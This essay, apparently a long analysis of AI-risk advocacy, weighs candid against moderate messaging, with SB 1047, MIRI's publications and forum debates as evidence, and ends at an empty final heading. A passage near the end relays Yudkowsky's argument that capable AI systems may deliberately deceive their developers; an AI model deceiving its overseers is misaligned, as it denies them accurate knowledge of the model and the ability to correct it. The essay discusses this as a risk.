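An organisation that decides to warn people about AI must also decide how much of its view to state. For example, a campaigner might expect superintelligence to kill everyone and want governments to forbid it. She could be candid and tell a senator exactly that. Or she could take a more moderate approach, warning that terrorists might misuse advanced models, which she also believes, and asking for a law that makes companies publish their safety tests.

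### How each approach should work

A moderate message should get a campaigner a second meeting with a senator, who can repeat it without embarrassment and grant the campaigner's request without much opposition. Once a reporting law exists, officials have to read the AI companies' reports, and what they find may persuade them to support stricter rules.

People who aren't worried about extinction can also support a moderate law for their own reasons. California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had such a coalition. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, a blog account based on anonymous supporters of the bill, describes how the Center for AI Safety combined its goals with those of Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster for academics. The film actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined them, and its letter to the governor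 focused on AI that copies actors' voices and takes their jobs.

A candid message should tell a senator how big the problem is. People judge a danger partly by what the person warning them asks for, so someone who asks for annual reports does not sound as if she expects to die.

Candour should also make it easier for others to speak. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as his main example. Suppose 100 researchers privately want a halt, and each will say so only after a certain number of others have. One needs nobody to go first, the next needs one person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first researcher speaks, the second follows, and eventually all 100 have spoken. But if the second researcher needs two people to go first instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. Only one researcher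 then appears to want a halt, although the group's private opinions are the same as before. One outsider who speaks regardless would be enough to lead everyone else in the stalled group to speak.

Nobody can observe these thresholds, so an organisation that speaks first can't know whether it will start a cascade or look like a crank. The model also applies only if the silent researchers privately agree, and people dispute whether they do.

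### The case for candour

In MIRI's May 2024 communications plan, Gretta Duleba gave three reasons for being blunt. Many organisations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, which left room for someone to say the same things in public. She also thought audiences were numb to ordinary politics and knew when they were being manipulated. Her most important reason was probably that MIRI wants drastic measures, and she didn't believe a softened message would motivate anyone to take them.

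The argument about a gap holds only while few people speak candidly. It supports MIRI's choice but doesn't imply that METR or a group that drafts bills should do the same. The argument about drastic measures depends on what an organisation wants, since one that would be satisfied with published safety tests doesn't need to persuade anyone to stop the whole industry.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the alignment company Conjecture, wanted everyone to be candid. They published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* in October 2023, after discussing a pause with investors, politicians and people in AI safety. They wrote that too many of these people thought stopping AGI development would be best but was infeasible, and that making an extreme demand would damage their credibility. These people would therefore ask for something feasible and be tactical in what they said, while avoiding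 outright falsehoods. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because by their definition a person lies if she hides her beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever she intends.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. They said that many people in AI safety endorsed these policies loudly but said much less about their belief that a saner world would stop AI development. Others then told Leahy and Alfour that they held a minority view and that development could continue in an acceptable way. Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Each person who kept quiet therefore made it harder for others to speak, much as in Granovetter's model. Leahy and Alfour admitted that anyone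 who started speaking honestly would be personally worse off at first, but they thought that coordinated honesty would gain more time than any scaling policy.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), Nate Soares argued on more practical grounds that candid messages are received better than people expect. He reasoned that listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of her view leads them to find it shameful. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would start improving itself and wipe everyone out, perhaps beginning within three years.

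This was one official at one dinner, and Soares was not free to share all the details. Some people have told him that such officials probably say what they know their supporters want to hear.

Soares was recommending candid content, which a speaker can deliver politely. In the comments on *A case for courage*, he gave "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" as an example of a courageous statement. By his standard, someone who is mainly worried about superintelligence is being cowardly if she says only that terrorists shouldn't get help from AI with biological weapons. He also disliked the argument that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is tiny, when the person making it thinks the chance is large. Another commenter explained that this argument often fails because people constantly hear that some remote possibility would be terrible and have learned to ignore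 such claims.

A commenter who had spent about a year at PauseAI originally hoped that people who joined for other reasons would come to worry about extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI got the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 opponents of AI art to share its material, but nobody acted on it. Its media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does.

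In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, Americans found warnings about jobs the most compelling and warnings about extinction the least. Both findings can be right. An artist may find a message about her livelihood compelling but not want to join a group that is really concerned with something else, though a trade union could probably recruit her with the same message.

### Whether silence is a lie

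The main reply to Leahy and Alfour came from a reader who thought their argument relied on redefining the word "lie". The reader argued that most people would call hiding a belief misleading, or perhaps a lie of omission, but not a lie. The reader also thought it honest to campaign for a second-best policy. For example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they pretend elsewhere that they don't want $20.

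The minimum-wage example shows where Leahy and Alfour are too strict, but it doesn't cover their strongest case. Campaigning for $15 misleads nobody, because everyone knows the campaigners might prefer $20. But in 2023 most politicians did not know that some of the people praising scaling policies would have preferred to stop scaling. If a listener would be very surprised to learn the speaker's real preference, the speaker has probably left a false impression.

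In November 2023 habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, publicly discussed the essay with OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and then moved to Washington. Both sympathised with both sides. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ said she had once held much the same view as Leahy and Alfour but had become more sympathetic to people who work with government. She had heard second-hand of someone whose congressional office took them less seriously after they mentioned existential risk. Staff in other offices had told her that the subject would be poorly received, though they gave no specific evidence.

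She also found the subject hard to fit into a meeting, because she had to explain many steps between "AI might take over" and the policy under discussion. So she was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and concentrate on a related risk that was also real, such as misuse by foreign adversaries. The difficulty of explaining the argument is a better reason for moderation than fear of ridicule, because an official who doesn't follow the argument learns nothing from hearing its conclusion.

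But OliviaJ also thought this kind of talk had a "missing mood". Someone who says that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that policy should balance innovation and safety, may not be lying, but they don't sound like they think we might all die. OliviaJ doubted that officials who heard only this would take even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe seriously enough to adopt the measures it might require. She disliked people speaking of "some chance" of a catastrophe they considered overwhelmingly likely, but leaned towards accepting silence in meetings where there was too much to explain.

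habryka drew the line at evasion. He recalled a Senate hearing at which a senator had already brought up apocalyptic risks from AI and asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, how likely they were and how soon they might come. Matheny answered that he didn't know. To habryka this seemed intentionally obscure, because the senator had already raised the subject and needed no long explanation. It could also have been true, since many people who worry about AI have no number they would defend under oath.

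Some staff in Washington asked friends not to mention their connections to others who worried about AI. His larger worry was that if officials later discovered that a close-knit group had hidden its links and motives, they might come to distrust everyone in it, and the group would have great difficulty proving that it had stopped. Discretion lets an organisation avoid the setbacks that candour brings, mostly at the start, but it risks much larger ones later.

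Both also doubted that Conjecture was the right messenger. According to *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Alfour had earlier pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because public criticism made diplomatic relations harder. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture. Alfour later discussed the request openly with habryka in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*. The episode shows that the essay's authors had felt the same temptation as the people they criticised, but it doesn't refute the essay.

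### Whether people are hiding anything

Soares's argument depends on many people holding a more alarming view than they express. He said that some people lack the courage of their convictions when they address elected officials because arguments among specialists have left them feeling less certain than they are. In the comments, a participant called Buck was sceptical, saying he knew no one who fitted that description. People he knew who had worked on SB 1047 were happy to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced so few constraints. Soares replied that very few people meet the standard he has in mind. He thought even the word "risks" lets a speaker treat the danger as small on one occasion and large on another.

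Someone can also sound timid because she holds a less extreme view. Another commenter, writing from the perspective of someone who puts the chance of disaster at about 25 percent, said he couldn't honestly tell people that AI development is ridiculous and should stop. He thought a movement to stop it would make things worse in many possible futures. He compared such a message to that of Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. A third participant thought that outsiders hear from people with this view only that a stop is naive, when many of them wish development would stop and consider the present situation unacceptable. The commenter who had made the Iran comparison agreed that he had sometimes made the mistake of leaving out this side of the view, and was trying to express it more often.

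This exchange makes the accusation of cowardice much harder to prove. A listener can't tell a moderate view from a softened extreme one from a single speech. She would need to know what the speaker says in private, and the people who know are usually friends or colleagues who would break a confidence by telling her.

Buck also objected to Soares's advice that people should share their concerns as if they were obvious and sensible. Buck thought a speaker should do this only with statements her audience already accepts or would accept immediately. If she treats a contentious claim as obvious, he argued, listeners wonder whether she thinks they are idiots or whether she is an ideologue, and they feel less free to ask why she believes it. He tries to signal that some claims are easier to accept than others, for example by treating "AI is a huge deal" as a simpler point than "the AI might want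 to take our stuff". Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He had mostly meant that people who disagree about whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent should start from their shared view that companies are trying to build superintelligence with little idea of what they are doing.

### SB 1047 as evidence for both sides

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut the models down. Supporters mostly described dangers short of extinction. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* warned of "mass harm" and damage to the economy, and said its signatories did not all agree about which risks were most concerning. But *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, posted on a forum where many readers already worried about AI, said the bill would decrease existential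 risk.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. One amendment barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties before a harm had occurred, unless there was an imminent threat to public safety. The Assembly then approved the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

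Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. One drafter, a friend of his, took the veto as proof that this advice was completely wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that diluting it a little more might have saved it.

Soares thought the bill had been so timid that politicians misunderstood it. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench established technology companies. Neither discussed regulation as a way to prevent extinction. Soares didn't blame them, because people who believed that everyone was about to die would be unlikely to propose annual reports. He thought listeners had noticed the mismatch and looked for another motive.

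Both theories predict a veto, so the veto isn't evidence for one over the other. If someone gives the two theories equal odds, and each implies a 60 percent chance that Newsom would reject the bill, she should still give them equal odds after he rejects it. The veto would favour one theory only if that theory had implied a higher chance of it. Soares accepts this, and wrote that he and his friend had each found a way to fit the evidence to what they already believed.

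The veto may also have had little to do with either theory. The bill had passed both houses comfortably and was popular with voters, so the decision was Newsom's alone. He wrote that by covering only the largest models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Supporters did not believe him. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* blames wealthy opponents, above all Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive an attempt to remove him from office. That is the losing side's account, but if donors did decide the matter, a blunter bill or a milder description of the danger might not have changed the result.

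The remarks by Cruz and Vance that Soares quotes are also weak evidence, because they were about regulation in general and neither man had a vote in the California legislature. Soares and his friends also disagreed about later remarks by both men. For example, after reading *AI 2027*, Vance was asked whether the government could pause if AI got out of control, and he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought this showed Vance was determined to race, while Soares thought Vance had begun to think about the real problem.

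Soares and his friend who helped draft the bill disagreed partly about its purpose. In the comments, Soares recalled telling the drafters that a franker bill would probably be less likely to pass but would do more good to the public conversation, though he warned that hindsight might have shaped the memory. If he remembered correctly, he and his friend roughly agreed about the bill's chances, but the friend wanted a law, while Soares cared more about what politicians would think the problem was. A sceptical commenter asked who would have switched from opposing to supporting the bill because it was stronger. Soares named nobody and replied that he had no strong opinion on whether a stronger bill would have been more likely to pass.

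### What a small law is worth

The same commenter thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it fell far short of what was needed. Soares judged its overall effect on the debate to be between neutral and quite bad. In his view, the bill gave everyone who heard of it the impression that annual safety reports could largely solve the problem, and that nobody who mentioned extinction would be taken seriously. He thought it may also have led prominent politicians in both parties to commit themselves against regulation.

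After the veto of SB 1047, some supporters proposed a much broader alliance with unions and campaigners against disinformation. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill, instead urged them to divide it into smaller bills on subjects such as audits, transparency and whistleblower protection. He also warned that coalition allies can help pass one bill and then push the next towards a different problem. Some of the actors who had supported SB 1047, for example, dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and simply disliked AI.

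California's next law was much closer to Ball's suggestion. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects some whistleblowers. It leaves out the audits and the shutdown requirement. The drafter who wanted SB 1047 watered down can fairly cite this as support, since the same governor signed a milder bill. It isn't proof, because in the intervening year AI had improved and experts Newsom appointed had published their own recommendations.

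A small law is worth most if it leads to a larger one. For example, a law requiring incident reports might give a future legislature the evidence it needs for stricter rules, or it might let lawmakers feel they have dealt with AI and move on. An organisation has time to find out which of these happens if it expects superintelligence in 20 years, but probably not if it expects it in three.

### Who endorsed the book, and who declined

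Soares's best evidence for candour came from the responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Yudkowsky showed to potential endorsers before publication. He was unusually open about who had declined to endorse it.

| Group approached | Response |
|---|---|
| National security professionals (about seven) | Five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise, and one had no time |
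| People the authors could reach through distant personal connections | Most gave a solid endorsement |
| Very famous people who received an unsolicited email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Many said they don't endorse books but offered an interview |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book privately |

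The national security result surprised Soares, and it should surprise anyone who thought serious people would laugh at the book. A MIRI supporter added in the comments that the endorsements would have been remarkable even if the authors had picked only the best ones, because there is usually no such praise to pick from.

The numbers are very small, though. Even if Soares had chosen the seven at random, five positive answers out of seven would be compatible with anywhere from about 36 to 92 percent of such professionals being willing to praise the book. He didn't, and he was counting from memory. He and his colleagues had tried to keep a table of everyone they approached, but it soon became chaotic.

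The refusals matter more to the argument, because defenders of moderation mostly claim that politicians will not publicly support an extreme message. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public, which is roughly what believers in a narrow Overton window would have predicted. Several of the national security endorsers had already left government, so they had less to lose than a senator facing an election. People who work in AI, who are best placed to judge the book's technical claims, mostly kept quiet as well, though some may have done so because of their employers.

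An endorser can also call the book important and hope that many people read it while doubting that anyone should ban superintelligence. The responses show that a candid message can win respect from people outside the field, but nobody sent the same people a more moderate book, so it is unclear whether a moderate message would have won as much or more.

The endorsements impressed the drafter of SB 1047, who told Soares that they didn't quite fit the drafter's view of where the Overton window was. The drafter was still unsure whether the bill should have been bolder, because candour that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. A commenter thought the window had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that officials had been receptive since he began meeting their staff in the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers had caused much of the shift. The endorsements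 don't show who is right, since they all date from the same period.

### Whether it helps to have both kinds of speaker

If nobody can show that one approach is better, the field might benefit from using both. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way an extreme group changes how much support the moderates in its movement receive. The effect is positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they make the whole movement look bad.

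Herbert Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) found that militant groups helped moderate civil rights organisations raise money. Outside donors gave the moderates much more in the 1960s as militant groups became more prominent. Donors may have wanted to strengthen the moderates against the militants, but the moderates were also winning famous victories in those years, which could have attracted the money anyway.

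Experiments can separate these causes better. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Participants read the same description of a moderate group alongside a description of a second group that was either radical or not. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

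That distinction matters for MIRI, which pursues a radical agenda through books, interviews and briefings. If the result carries over to AI, MIRI's demand for a halt may do little to make a modest bill look reasonable. A group that blocked roads might help the moderates more. In a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, although other differences between people might explain part of the link.

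Radical tactics can also backfire. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved some white Americans towards the Republicans, while peaceful protests earlier in the decade had helped the civil rights cause. In the comments on *A case for courage*, boazbarak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, argued that radicals often delay the causes they support, even when people later decide they were right. He was replying to commenters who wanted to stigmatise AI developers as evil. Some of these commenters had brought up Nazi officials, and he said such comparisons made him not want to talk to the people making them. This is a small example of a negative flank effect, since the comparisons put off someone whose cooperation alignment organisations would like to have.

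No one appears to have run these experiments about AI. Researchers could fairly easily show people a proposal for safety reports, either alone or next to MIRI's call for a halt, and compare how many support it in each case.

Even a positive effect might not give MIRI what it wants, because it increases support for the moderates, and MIRI considers most moderate policies inadequate. The contrast can also hurt the candid speaker, since the moderates look reasonable partly because she looks extreme. Leahy and Alfour complained of this when people used scaling policies to dismiss a moratorium.

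When people tell OliviaJ that the field should take a "portfolio approach" to openness, she asks what the allocation should be. habryka thought that people working inside institutions and people pressuring those institutions from outside would inevitably get in each other's way, though having both might still be right. Moderate speakers could reduce the friction by being willing to answer a direct question about their views. If a lobbyist asks a senator for safety reports and the senator asks whether she would prefer a halt, she can say yes and explain that she is asking for reports because she thinks they can pass. She may lose some influence with that senator, but the next person who asks for a halt will no longer look like the only one who wants it.

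## What is lost and gained by waiting to speak

An organisation that decides to be candid can still speak too late to help, or so early that nobody listens. Delays can occur at several stages. A researcher may hold a view for years before writing it down, then show it only to colleagues, and eventually warn the public without a policy to propose. MIRI has been slow at each stage, for different reasons.

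### From holding a view to writing it down

In December 2019, MIRI thought the research programme it had begun in 2017 was making steady progress, but was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, Nate Soares admitted that the programme had largely failed. Part of the problem was that it moved too slowly. Soares wrote that the field was "working under a deadline", so a slow project could be worth dropping even if it might eventually succeed.

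MIRI's staff took longer to publish their view of humanity's overall prospects. In late 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations in which Yudkowsky and others argued about how hard alignment was. MIRI later recalled that Yudkowsky wrote around that time that the situation looked "incredibly grim". In its write-ups from this period, MIRI also warned readers against giving up or adopting more hopeful assumptions. It thought any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction, and that people who had stayed realistic would be better placed to use it.

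Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022, gave the detailed argument in 43 numbered points. The central one is that scientists usually solve hard problems after many failed attempts, whereas the first serious failure with a powerful enough AI would kill everyone. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

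The preamble to *AGI Ruin* explains part of the delay. Yudkowsky had tried several times to write a well-organised list, but readers came with different objections, and some were upset if he didn't answer theirs first. Because the alternative was to publish nothing, he eventually published a list he considered poorly organised. Near the end he complained that nobody else had written it, even though he had been busy with other things "for the last five years or so". This suggests he had thought since about 2017 that somebody should write it.

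Yudkowsky may have lost hope even earlier. A commenter on *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, recalled an interview in which he said, "I did my crying in 2015". This account is second-hand, and it would be odd for MIRI to start a large new research programme in 2017 if its founder had no hope at all.

*AGI Ruin* expresses some regret about timing. Yudkowsky wrote that a world likely to survive would have had a written plan decades earlier. He had also tried hard to find people who could replace him before his health got worse. But he blamed the situation on the shortage of such people and did not describe the delay as a decision to keep quiet.

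### From insiders to the public

Anyone could read *AGI Ruin* online, but Yudkowsky wrote it for people who already knew the basic arguments, and he told others to find a different introduction. His TIME article for the general public came out between nine and ten months later, more than a year after MIRI began publishing the conversations.

MIRI gave no sign in 2020 that it was considering a public campaign. Its December update listed three possible long-term strategies, all of them ways of doing alignment research. The replies to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a question that a long-time reader posted on LessWrong, suggest some reasons. Two people recalled that the field used to expect a small group to build AGI out of public view, a project that voters and regulators could have done little about. A third, who organised volunteers to explain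 AI safety online, wrote that the field's thinkers had very little faith in public discussion and sometimes discouraged broad outreach.

MIRI was surprised by how reasonably the public responded in 2023, which suggests that its earlier lack of faith in the public was partly a mistake. It could have found this out sooner by talking to more non-specialists, though people who had never used ChatGPT might have been less interested.

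### From a warning to a policy

In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky wrote that there was no plan, and he did not propose a policy. He argued that people couldn't simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. Even if all the leading developers held back, he said, they would only postpone the problem unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. His TIME article both warned the public and asked governments for something close to that halt, an enforced worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

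Such a demand still leaves officials much to work out. MIRI launched its technical governance programme in 2024 and dates both its research agenda on an off-switch and its draft international agreement to 2025. A government persuaded by the TIME article in March 2023 would have waited roughly two years or more for these details from MIRI.

The article also shows why details need preparation. MIRI did not foresee how people would react to a passage about airstrikes on data centres, and a staff member who helped edit the draft later called the wording a mistake. The LessWrong copy has several addenda clarifying the proposal.

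| Date | Publication | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Admission that the 2017 research programme had largely failed | Supporters and donors |
| Late 2021 | Conversations about the difficulty of alignment | Alignment researchers |
| June 2022 | *AGI Ruin* | Alignment researchers |
| March 2023 | TIME article calling for a moratorium | General public |
| 2025 | Off-switch research agenda and draft international agreement | Policymakers and governance researchers |

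### Too little time to prepare

The reader who posted the LessWrong question in 2023 asked why nobody had prepared for the time when the public would care about AI, but did not think the field should have campaigned before then. Preparation could have included trained spokespeople, introductions for every level of education, and contacts in government.

One researcher who replied had chosen to work at an AI company partly to advise people making important decisions. The researcher had expected public interest eventually, but not so suddenly, and had assumed the field could gradually make stronger demands as it persuaded more people. With more warning, the researcher would have wanted some "huge asks" ready. Someone writing a non-technical book on AI safety had started in June 2022, hoped to publish in October 2023, and wished it had been sooner. This writer thought a large donor should have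 spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI and other catastrophic risks.

Others defended the field. One pointed out that it had been tiny until 2022, and that several people had done well by starting early, such as Rob Miles with his YouTube channel in 2017 and Kelsey Piper with her journalism at Vox in 2018. This person thought a media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years, because nobody knew which policies to ask for or which counterarguments to expect. Another noted that many futures were possible, so the field might have prepared for the wrong one.

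Someone else rejected the question's premise and thought public communication had gone well since ChatGPT, with sympathetic newspaper coverage and British government funding for AI safety. This person credited 20 years of groundwork. A policy worker in Washington added that most people working on AI policy there had started before 2022, and that there had been direct successes in restricting China's access to AI chips. So some preparation had happened where LessWrong readers couldn't see it.

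The objection that plans go out of date is much stronger for a draft bill than for a book explaining why superintelligence might be dangerous. The basic argument for that danger had changed little in years, yet MIRI's staff needed more than a year after the TIME article to write an introduction for newcomers. They could have done that work before 2023 without any public attention.

### How silence spreads

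In October 2017, Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* described another cost of waiting. It opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three students neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time.

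If three students each had a 75 percent chance of responding and ignored one another, nobody would respond in only 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1.6 percent, of groups. In the experiment, nobody responded in five of the eight groups, or 62.5 percent. The sample is small, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Each student probably saw that the others looked calm and stayed calm too, which reassured everyone else.

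Yudkowsky thought people in this position are mainly afraid of looking foolish. In *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* he argued that people leave a building more readily for a fire alarm than for smoke under a door, even though the smoke is better evidence of a fire, because the alarm makes it socially safe to leave. He expected no equivalent for AGI, and MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people can either act anyway or wait "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

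If he is right, an organisation that keeps quiet loses a chance to persuade people and also leads others to think there is nothing to worry about. This can also happen inside the field. In 2025, someone who selects featured posts on LessWrong wrote that they had sometimes been more cautious about sharing their views than they now wished, and that other people's messages urging caution had contributed significantly. The statements by AI company staff in September 2026 fit this pattern, since several spoke only after a colleague had.

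A commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* suggested that people obey fire alarms largely because schools have drilled them since childhood. If so, speaking early would be less effective on its own, because people who have never practised for the emergency may believe a warning and still not know what to do.

Yudkowsky's prediction that nothing would work as an alarm has held up less well than his account of why people stay silent. ChatGPT's release made AI risk a respectable subject within months, although experts still disagreed about the danger. People could try ChatGPT for themselves, which may have persuaded them more than another expert's opinion would have.

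### When others explain the issue first

If the people who worry about extinction say little in public, others will shape how the public thinks about AI. In a reply in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, someone who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, said that its staff discussed this problem in about 2019, when hostility was growing between researchers who worried about catastrophe and those who worried about present harms such as discrimination. This person thought the quarrel had a decent chance of getting much worse once AI risk became mainstream. The proposed remedy was to help each side attend the other's conferences and to write papers explaining one side's concerns in the other's terms.

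Nobody had time to do it, because the institute had dozens of such topics that each deserved its own organisation, and each got perhaps a fifth of one junior person's time. An attempt to test public messages about catastrophic risks also made no progress for lack of staff. When Timnit Gebru and others attacked the pause letter in 2023 for ignoring present harms, the quarrel became public much as predicted.

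This is one person's recollection, and a few conference visits might not have reconciled people who disagreed about which companies and policies to blame. The same person still thought the institute had chosen well. Its senior researcher Toby Ord was writing *The Precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's survival that United Nations officials later read. The institute therefore gave up one form of early communication for another that probably reached more influential people.

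### Suspicion of late candour

Listeners who learn that a researcher has been worried for years may wonder why she didn't tell them and what else she is holding back. A commenter on *What just happened?* recommended openness for a different reason, arguing that the field's clever strategies had done no better than ethics a five-year-old would understand. The commenter concluded that people should follow those simple rules, including the rule not to "lie or strategically hide your views".

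MIRI was fairly open about its pessimism but secretive about some of its research. In 2020 it kept most results private by default and warned that its public papers did not represent its work as a whole. This secrecy made its admission of failure hard to use as evidence. Soares didn't know whether the programme had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, because the problem was so hard, or because the theory was wrong. Outsiders who couldn't read the research had even less chance of finding out, so they had to take MIRI's pessimism partly on trust.

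Nobody seems to have measured how much trust an organisation loses by revealing its views late. The loss is probably small if the organisation can show that it changed its mind recently, and larger if private messages later show that it held the view all along.

### Waiting for better evidence

A warning backed by experimental evidence is harder to dismiss than one based on philosophical argument. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to his blog's readers and admitted that he should have accepted earlier that AI was likely to endanger humanity in his lifetime. It took "empirical reality", along with good writing, to convince him. Many scientists probably also wait for evidence, so an argument made to them in 2015 might have achieved little.

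Waiting for evidence is risky if the evidence comes late. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that many alignment problems will not appear naturally until AI systems are already dangerous. For example, a system has to be fairly capable before it can deliberately deceive its developers, and he expected about half of the problems to appear after deception does. He also argued that people who can predict a later change of mind should make it now. Young scientists usually start out optimistic about a hard problem and become more cautious after failing to solve it. If the first failure would kill everyone, they have to become cautious before they fail.

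The advice is sound for anyone who can predict how her opinion will change. But sceptics don't expect future evidence to alarm them, so the argument gives them no reason to worry today. An organisation trying to reach them may have to wait for results, or produce some, as Palisade Research does with its demonstrations.

### Waiting for a receptive public

People tend to take AI risk seriously only once they believe very capable AI is coming. Hinton and Bengio became much more worried as their expectations of AI rose, and before ChatGPT few politicians had reason to think about the subject. On this view, no campaign in 2018, however good, could have made governments as interested as they were in 2023.

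Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety timed his work to match interest in AI. In his reply to the LessWrong question, he said he had expected a flood of interest by 2022. He thought Google would soon see language models as a threat to its search engine, and well-connected people at a rich person's party were becoming anxious about AI even before ChatGPT. That year he did much less technical work and wrote introductory material instead. He finished a paper arguing that natural selection would favour AIs over humans, then held it for months until OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought an earlier paper, for AI researchers, had come out about a year too soon.

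Another participant doubted that the wait helped. If a paper comes out early, other researchers have time to build on it, and journalists can still interview its author later as someone who saw the problem coming. Hendrycks lost little by waiting in any case, because he had already done the writing. He may have lost more in April 2023, when interest was very high. He had a viable draft of a long overview of catastrophic AI risks but decided to restructure and lengthen it.

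### Waiting until views are settled

An organisation will find it hard to campaign before it has decided what to ask for. MIRI held no formal fundraiser in 2020, partly because it preferred to make its case to donors when its plans were "more solid". If it had launched a public campaign that winter, it could have said that alignment was going badly. But it had no policy it believed in, and its leaders were still looking for a new research plan.

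One participant in the 2023 discussion thought the field's main difficulty was that people had to be persuaded to do something useful as well as to worry, and nobody had a good plan for them to follow. The participant added that people had acted on their worries before by founding OpenAI, which sped up AI. The questioner replied that an imperfect measure, such as regulating large training runs, could still gain time.

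An organisation can avoid much of this problem by telling the public what it doesn't know. In late 2021, MIRI could have said clearly and accurately, "We think this could kill everyone and we don't yet have a good plan." That probably would not have made a very effective campaign, but it would have let other people start looking for a policy.

### The fear of a false alarm

An early warning can also make people less likely to trust a later one. A commenter on *Communications in Hard Mode*, a new MIRI employee's account of the job, supported "moving slowly to conserve credibility" and thought that respectability might be overrated but credibility was not.

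After attention to AI risk surged in spring 2023, some people in the field feared that their success had come too soon. They thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away. By 2028, the public might have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms but nothing close to extinction. The 2023 warnings would then look silly, and politicians who had supported them would be embarrassed, perhaps just as the danger was becoming acute. The people with this concern suggested that campaigners say clearly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, avoid celebrating, and stay on good terms with researchers who studied present harms, because those researchers' predictions would probably come true first.

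Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would conclude that the fuss had been about nothing. But if AI cured diseases and hurt few people, the public might decide that the doomers had tried to stop something wonderful.

How much trust a failed warning should cost depends on how confident it was. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a campaigner is right and that there is no danger at all. If the campaigner says there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years, and none happens, the listener's trust in her should fall only from 50 to 47 percent:

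0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

If she had said 90 percent, it should fall to 9 percent. A campaigner therefore loses little by warning early if she states her uncertainty and people remember it. They may not, because "AI could kill us all" is much easier to remember than a percentage and a date.

### How the fears look in late 2026

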